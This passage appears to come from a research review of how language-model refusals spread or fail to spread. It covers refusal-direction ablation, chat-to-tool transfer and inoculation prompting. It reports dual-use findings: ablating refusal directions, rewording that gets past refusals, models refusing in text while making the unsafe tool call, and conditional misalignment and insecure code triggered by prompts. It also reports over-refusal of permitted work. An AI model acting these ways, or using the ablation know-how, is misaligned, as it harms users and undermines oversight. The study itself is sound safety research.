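| Harmless prompts wrongly refused | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
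| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A simple model can explain why single directions work well for steering but poorly for removal. In this model, each direction is the sum of a shared part and a unique part. All the parts have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between any two directions is then 0.5, within the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding any direction adds the whole shared part. Removing the hate-speech direction from the activations for a crime prompt removes only half of the shared part, but removing the average of all 11 directions removes all of it.

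The removal figures still need some caution, because Joad and colleagues also write that removing the general safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low percentages in the first row.

They found further evidence of a shared part with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, and many others were active in only one or a few. Refusal directions also exist outside transformers, the usual architecture for language models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a direction taken from a transformer still controlled refusal after the researchers rotated it into the activation space of a model with a different architecture.

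### What a shared mechanism predicts for linked topics

If refusals about many topics depend on one mechanism, a model should refuse a linked topic whenever that topic's representation activates the mechanism strongly enough. This should hold whether the link is an association, a shared category or a belief.

For example, suppose a model refuses any question with a refusal score above 5. After refusal training, questions about cinnabar score 7. The documents about Tarnholt have also taught the model to activate a fraction λ of its cinnabar representation whenever someone mentions the town. The score for a hotel question is then

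score(hotel in Tarnholt) = 2 + 7λ

where 2 is the score without the link. With λ = 0.3 the score is 4.1 and the model answers. With λ = 0.5 it is 5.5 and the model refuses. A refusal rate of zero could therefore hide a good deal of transfer, which researchers could detect by comparing scores as well as refusals across the four arms.

The same reasoning applies to longer chains. If a festival connects Tarnholt with cinnabar, and each link passes on half of the activation, λ falls to 0.25 and the score to 3.75. The model would then refuse prompts one link away but not those two links away, although the underlying effect had only weakened.

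This prediction depends on models refusing harmless prompts through the same mechanism as harmful ones, and the evidence for that is mixed. In Joad and colleagues' Qwen model, removing the direction for wrongly refused harmless prompts also removed 73.5 per cent of the refusals of harmful prompts, which suggests a common mechanism. But *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations for wrongly refused prompts lay among those for prompts that the model answered. If the activations for refused prompts about Tarnholt also lie there, the refusal score would not detect those refusals.

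### Recognising harm without refusing

Models represent the harmfulness of a request partly separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computed a direction for each in the model's activations. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 per cent. In another task, however, the two directions had opposite effects.

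Measuring both the harmfulness and refusal directions could help show whether a model refuses questions about Tarnholt only because the documents made the town seem hazardous. If so, the questions should score highly for harmfulness. If they score highly only for refusal, the trained refusal has probably spread without making the town seem more dangerous.

A model can also detect harm and still answer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found almost the same harmfulness direction in English and several Indian languages, with cosine similarities of about 0.9. But this direction was nearly at right angles to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal. The model could therefore detect harm equally well in every language and still refuse more often in some than in others. A similar separation might explain why the models Vasisht and colleagues tested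 often recognised that a narrower concept belonged to a refused one but answered the question anyway.

Models may also differ in which judgements lead to a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3. As more of the activations that represent moral content were swapped, the effect on the model's moral judgements grew, reaching 66 per cent of the effect of a full swap. The effect on refusal levelled off at about 24 per cent, roughly the same as from swapping the harm direction alone. But in Llama-3.1-8B, moral content affected refusals about as much as it affected moral judgements.

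The evidence for OLMo-3 is inconclusive because there are so few pairs, and the confidence interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. If the difference between models is real, believing that something is wrong would lead to refusals more easily in some models than in others. A model that refuses only what it considers harmful would have to learn that a monoculture lawn does harm, not just that Gramenism forbids it.

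### Refusals that begin with the same words

The shared mechanism may come partly from the wording of refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced it to the first token of the training answers in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. For a refusal that begins with token t, a training step pushes the final activations towards

w(t) − Σ p(k) · w(k)

where w(k) is the vector the model uses to predict token k, and p(k) is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry", then w(t) is the same for every prompt. Training pushes the activations for questions about bombs, fraud and poisons in much the same direction, although the topics have little in common.

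Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which is close to 1 when a set of vectors varies almost entirely along one direction. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all the refusals begin alike and 4 if they are split evenly among four openings. For sets of 60 harmful prompts, the activations had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, measured relative to the average harmless prompt. Simulated training steps on refusals gave similar values. The main direction of these steps matched the refusal direction only moderately (cosine similarity 0.56), so the first token explains only part of that direction.

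Labunets then fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with between 1 and 16 different tokens. When the versions had reached similar refusal rates, removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals in those trained on more varied openings. The starting model was already a finished chat model, so the new refusals may have relied on a mechanism it already had. Labunets did not test whether varied openings reduce the spread of refusals to other topics.

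The moral refusals of 1a3orn's Catholic model reused a sentence from its non-moral ones, which hints that wording could help show where a refusal came from. Researchers could begin every cinnabar refusal in the training data with an unusual phrase. If refusals about Tarnholt began with the same phrase, they would probably come from the new training rather than from earlier refusal training. The four-arm test would still be needed to separate the effect of the link from general over-refusal, which might also use the phrase.

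### Refusals in base models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that three base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, while the chat models built from them refused 90 per cent. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction from the chat model also controlled refusals in the base model. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two base models already had.

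To check whether chatbot conversations in the pretraining data explained this, Kissane and colleagues also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but more bluntly than its chat version, and removing a single direction did not stop the refusals. One of the researchers added in the discussion of the results that Pythia 12B, another model with older training data, refused 13 per cent. All these rates are imprecise because small changes to the prompt can strongly affect how a base model answers.

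Other base models have much less of a refusal mechanism. Labunets found that the base version of OLMo-2 1B hardly refused at all. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal directions of the base and finished OLMo-3 models had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, about twice what chance would produce. In these models, most of the mechanism seems to have developed after pretraining.

When training on one harmful topic leads to refusals about another, the training may therefore have created the connection or only made an existing one easier to trigger. The four-arm test can't always distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a hotel question scores 3.5 without the link and 4.5 with it, because the documents make Tarnholt seem hazardous. If refusal training lowers the refusal threshold for every topic from 5 to 4, the model refuses only when it has both the link and the training. The formula then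 gives the maximum indirect transfer of 100 percentage points, even if the training was about lock-picking rather than cinnabar. A control model with the same link documents but a different trained refusal would also refuse the hotel question, showing that the effect doesn't depend on which refusal was trained.

### Does the direction track danger or grammar?

In an analysis posted on an AI safety forum, the author argues that what looks like a refusal direction mostly reflects grammatical register. The author tested nine models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had two commands, one harmful and one harmless, such as to write a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle. The other two sentences were a harmful and a harmless statement about the same things.

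Whether a sentence was a command or a statement accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in its score, after setting aside the other factors, and whether it was harmful accounted for about 8 per cent. The harmless version of a sentence often scored higher than the harmful one.

This result is preliminary and doesn't overturn the earlier findings. The author computed the direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful and harmless instructions. The author also did not test whether adding or removing the direction changes how often a model refuses, and a direction can separate commands from statements without having much to do with refusal.

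The result is still a reason to match the grammar of prompts when comparing refusal scores between topics. The four-arm test avoids differences in grammar because every model gets the same questions about Tarnholt.

### Overlap between safety domains

Mushtaq and colleagues searched the original models for signs of which refusals would disappear together. For each domain, they used 200 prompts to compute a concept vector, the main direction in the activations for that domain. They measured how closely the vectors for cybersecurity and safety matched the activations for prompts from other domains. They used layer 5 because earlier work suggested that models begin deciding whether to refuse in the early to middle layers.

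In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts. When the researchers removed refusals about cybersecurity, safety also lost more refusals than any other untargeted domain. The safety vector overlapped with every other domain, and removing refusals about safety had a much broader effect. Developers might therefore be able to use concept vectors to identify likely side effects before any training.

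The evidence for this is limited, since the comparison covers only two targeted domains and the paper reports the overlap only for Mistral. Toxicity also fits poorly, because Mistral kept nearly all its refusals of toxic prompts despite the overlap. Prompts for different domains came from different datasets, so some of the similarity may reflect the prompts' style. In Chen and colleagues' study of forgotten personal details, gradients predicted spread better than internal representations did, so comparing both measures on refusals would be useful.

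Concept vectors could also be used to study learned associations. The documents about Tarnholt might make a model's activations for Tarnholt more similar to the cinnabar vector. If the models with the greatest increase in similarity later refused the most hotel questions, that would support the idea that refusals spread through shared representations.

### Finding out when the transfer happens

Internal measurements could also help show whether a refusal transfers through mediated learning or chaining at test. With mediated learning, questions about cinnabar would activate the model's representation of Tarnholt during refusal training, and the model would learn to refuse questions about both. With chaining, a question about Tarnholt would activate the representation of cinnabar during the test, which would trigger the refusal.

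Researchers could first record whether each of these activations occurs. But a representation can be active without having any effect, so they would also need to remove it, much as Wong and colleagues silenced a brain region in rats at different times. The table shows what each account predicts for refusals about hotels in Tarnholt.

| Intervention | Mediated learning | Chaining at test |
|---|---|---|
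| Remove the Tarnholt representation while training refusals about cinnabar | Refusals disappear | Refusals remain |
| Remove the cinnabar representation while asking about Tarnholt | Refusals remain | Refusals disappear |

After the intervention during training, researchers should check that the model still learned to refuse questions about cinnabar. They should also remove the representation of an unrelated town as a control, because any interference with training might reduce how far refusal spreads. If neither intervention had an effect, the model might be using both routes, or the researchers might not have removed the whole representation.

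No one appears to have published a test of either intervention on a trained refusal. The closest evidence is from Hahm and colleagues' prompting and steering experiments, in which learned links operated at test time.

Chaining may still have limits. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models failed to combine separately learned facts without written reasoning, but succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or prompt. A model in the four-arm test learns the link from documents and the refusal from later question-and-answer examples, which is closer to the case where models failed. However, partly activating the cinnabar representation might be enough to cause a refusal.

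## Where trained refusals stop in finished models

Tests of finished models show where refusals stop in practice, but most of these tests do not involve a linked topic. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to extract mercury from cinnabar, but looks up the instructions once it has a web-search tool. This is a failure of direct generalisation, because the refusal does not carry over to another form of the same request. It is relevant to linked topics only because it shows that a refusal can depend on the form of a request instead of its meaning. A model whose refusals about cinnabar depend on form might answer a question about Tarnholt just because the question looks different, even if the model has learned the link.

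In 2024, researchers found that rewording a harmful request could alone get past the refusals of leading chat models. Other work that year found that ordinary questions close in meaning to a refused request could also draw harmful answers. Newer evaluations test larger changes of form and find that refusals often don't carry over from chat to tool use or from one language to another.

### From chat to tool use

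A model with tools can take actions, for example by issuing a command that transfers money. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to such commands. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it requested protected health data or skipped a required approval.

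The table shows how often each model made an unsafe call, depending on whether it had refused the chat version. The last column follows from the other rates in the paper.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
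| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |

Every model made unsafe calls less often for requests it had refused in chat than for other requests, so some of the caution carries over to tool use. But in Qwen3-14B, a refusal in chat is a weak predictor of what the model will do with tools. Command R's low rates are also less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

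The two versions differ in wording as well as in the presence of tools, because only the tool versions name specific tools. A second chat version in different words would show how much of the gap comes from wording alone. Safety reminders in the system prompt narrowed the gap, reducing unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 37 to 11 per cent in Llama and from 63 to 39 per cent in Qwen, compared with a neutral system prompt.

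Gupta and colleagues also looked for where inside the models the refusal was lost. In four of the five, activations moved less far along the refusal direction when tools were present. In all five, a lower refusal score predicted an unsafe call. The researchers then reset the score to its value in the chat version. This prevented 13 to 90 per cent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping tool calls rather than making them safer. The weakened connection between the request and the refusal mechanism therefore explains only part of the failure.

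*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested what happens when a developer adds new refusals, which the evidence above does not show. The researchers fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then gave them the same requests with a tool for fetching web pages. The training reduced harmful tool calls in the three cases where the model could still use the tool normally for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained, and each result comes from a single training run. Refusals trained in text can therefore carry over to actions, at least partly, when the requests stay the same.

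Models can also refuse a request in writing while making a tool call to carry it out. A third of the harmful calls that Nawal and colleagues recorded came with a written refusal. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports prohibited calls accompanied by refusal wording. A call that only fetches a page does little harm by itself, but one that transfers money would do more.

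In an experiment that bears more directly on linked topics, Nawal and colleagues split 147 harmful requests into a topic, such as a controlled substance, an operation, such as explaining how to produce it, and a phrase asking for detail, then replaced or removed each part. Across seven open models, making the operation harmless changed the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for making the topic harmless. The effect of the operation varied widely and was reversed in Mistral-7B. If refusals depend mainly on what the user wants done, a question about hotels in Tarnholt contains little that would trigger one, because its only connection to the cinnabar questions is an association with their topic.

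Models can also make the opposite error and be too cautious. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) varied whether a task looked risky or routine and, separately, whether the agent had permission to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5 per cent of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 per cent of authorised tasks that looked risky. Its caution evidently extended to tasks that only resembled forbidden ones. These figures can't show whether that came from a specific learned association or from general over-refusal.

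### Behaviour tied to the training context

A refusal may not carry over because it has become tied to a regular feature of the training data. If every refusal example has the same system prompt, format or style of question, a model can lower its loss by refusing only when that feature is present, without learning the broader rule.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used this tendency to keep unwanted behaviour from spreading. They add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning examples, then leave it out after training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half of them in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered general questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only,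 the trained model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt makes Spanish unsurprising, so the loss on the Spanish answers is already low and training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the prompt. The prompt must describe the behaviour for this to work. For models trained on insecure code, a prompt about subtle errors in the code reduced emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors did not.

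A learned association can also limit what a model generalises from training. Tan and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capital letters when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. When Bob's name was in the system prompt during this second stage, the model learned to capitalise without learning to use Spanish in general, much as if the prompt had explicitly mentioned Spanish. Alice's name had a weaker effect.

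This is some evidence that a link from earlier training can operate while a model is learning something else, as mediated learning requires. But unlike in sensory preconditioning, the first stage trained the behaviour itself, and the link reduced how far the later learning generalised.

Behaviour that seems to have gone may return when a prompt resembles the training context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data, under 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A system prompt that asked for answers in a code template raised this to 25 per cent. When only a fifth of the data was insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22 per cent.

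Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the template was 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without it.

Another experiment in the same paper comes close to testing a linked topic. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. When the user was bored on a road trip, the rate was zero, but it was 8.7 per cent when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

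The recipes did not concern jobs at sea, so the behaviour seems to have spread through an association the model learned in pretraining. The harmless recipes may have confined the behaviour to fish, while the association extended it slightly further. But the researchers sampled only 100 answers per question, so each rate represents fewer than ten misaligned answers, and they selected these questions as examples. A model trained on poisonous cakes and harmless fish dishes would be a useful control. If it gave as many misaligned answers about the sea as this one, the link with fish would not be the cause.

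Inoculation also leaves the behaviour easy to elicit with a prompt. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training on facts that match Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that prompt, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without inoculation. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100 per cent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, though this rate varied widely between models. When the models were trained with a second inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts elicited the persona, so the pattern does not hold for every inoculation prompt.

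O'Brien and colleagues found something similar with the new token whose meaning came from their documents. Negating the training prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced misaligned answers. So a prompt may need the right meaning for training to tie a behaviour to it, even though a roughly similar prompt is enough to trigger that behaviour later.

If refusals behave the same way, the test with Harlow red is harder to interpret. A model that has read "Harlow red contains no cinnabar" might refuse to discuss the paint even if it believes the sentence, because the wording resembles the context in which it learned to refuse. This is only a possibility, since none of these experiments trained a refusal.

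### Refusals triggered by incidental features

Developers assemble the training data for a finished model from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models also learn accidental patterns from these datasets, such as a correlation between a style of question and a type of answer.

The clearest example involving refusals is Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. It refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. The researchers searched the data and found several examples in which the assistant declined to give technical details of that phone. These examples were presumably meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions that contained the phone's name.

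The phone appeared in the refusal examples, so it was part of the trained topic, and the refusal spread too widely within that topic. This explanation doesn't need a chain between topics. The result shows how little training data such spread can take. It also suggests that a name can become a stronger trigger than the reason for refusing, which would favour spread by co-occurrence over spread by implication.

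Murray and colleagues built an automated search to find such failures in other models. It breaks prompts down into features, such as formal language or a mention of finance, and writes new prompts with the features that have caused the most failures so far. The search for unjustified refusals produced 75 prompts per model. All 75 caused unjustified refusals in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, compared with 13 per cent in Gemini 3 and 1 per cent in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these rates do not measure how often the models refuse ordinary users.

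In one case, Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, calling it dangerous and probably illegal. One function in the request was called "purchaseVoucher" and another retrieved a list of invoices. These financial words may have linked the request to refusals about fraud, so that refusal spread by association. But Anthropic has not published the training data, so we can't rule out that similar programming requests were among the refusal examples.

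When the researchers reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the models still failed, with an average failure rate in the tens of per cent in most of their experiments. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made failures in the Claude models much rarer. A four-arm test could therefore find less indirect transfer with a long system prompt than without one, so anyone running such a test should report whether they used one.

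The best evidence that the training data cause these patterns comes from models denying claims rather than refusing requests. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false claim about an invention, such as the assumption in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained models on different mixtures of data and found that the models denied fewer true claims when the mixture had fewer such corrections or more examples of true claims. Adding examples of true claims resembles López-Ávila and colleagues' addition of harmless counterparts to their refusal training.

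### Restricted topics and unrelated tasks

Political restrictions provide another natural test of how far refusals spread, because a restricted topic can appear in a request that has nothing to do with politics. Several Chinese models treat such topics differently from other political subjects. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests based on benign claims, but only 18 per cent of those based on 50 factual claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models tested, the drop was under 10 percentage points. These requests concern the restricted topic directly, so the results show only that some models have a refusal that could spread to unrelated requests.

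CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examines the effect of including such a topic in programming tasks. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, the same 50 coding tasks under 121 system prompts that differed only in whom the code was for. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of the time when the code was for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Western models almost always wrote the code.

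The quality of the code changed too, though the evidence is weaker. Without any added phrase, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained code that was vulnerable to attack, close to the 16 per cent that the website Lawfare gives for a Western open model in the same test. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Each task was run five times, which would make 250 answers per system prompt and put the 95 per cent interval for the increase at roughly 1 to 16 points. With more than 100 system prompts, a few differences of that size would arise by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but mentions no correction for the number of comparisons.

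A refusal rate of 45 per cent is far too high to be chance, so refusal did extend to an unrelated task. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes noted that helping Falun Gong might be against policy, decided to focus on the technical question and drafted a detailed plan, but then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer. This mismatch suggests that the refusal was tied to Falun Gong's name and not reasoned from a belief.

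This case still does not involve an indirect link, because the system prompt names Falun Gong and the model does not have to recall any connection. The equivalent for cinnabar would be refusing to build a website for a cinnabar museum. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have given the names negative associations, and that the insecure code is a form of emergent misalignment, but says that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

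It is unclear whether every copy of the model behaves this way. CrowdStrike ran the published model without the filters of DeepSeek's own app, so the refusals it saw must come from the model's weights. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers diverged from those of other models, while the answers of a version hosted by Amazon did not. The two studies measured different things, and the hosted version may have had different settings or further training.

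Refusals can also depend on the language of the prompt. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models answered politically sensitive questions factually in English, but refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. The models detected the sensitive concept in both languages, so the language changed how they connected the concept to a response. Like the difference between chat and tools, this is a difference in form.

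A small change to CrowdStrike's test would bring it closer to sensory preconditioning. Researchers could ask the model for a ticketing website for Shen Yun, a dance company founded by Falun Gong practitioners, without mentioning the movement, and compare the refusal rate with the rate for another dance company. A higher rate for Shen Yun would be consistent with refusal spreading along a learned association. But DeepSeek may have directly trained the model to refuse questions about Shen Yun, and outsiders can't rule that out without the training data.
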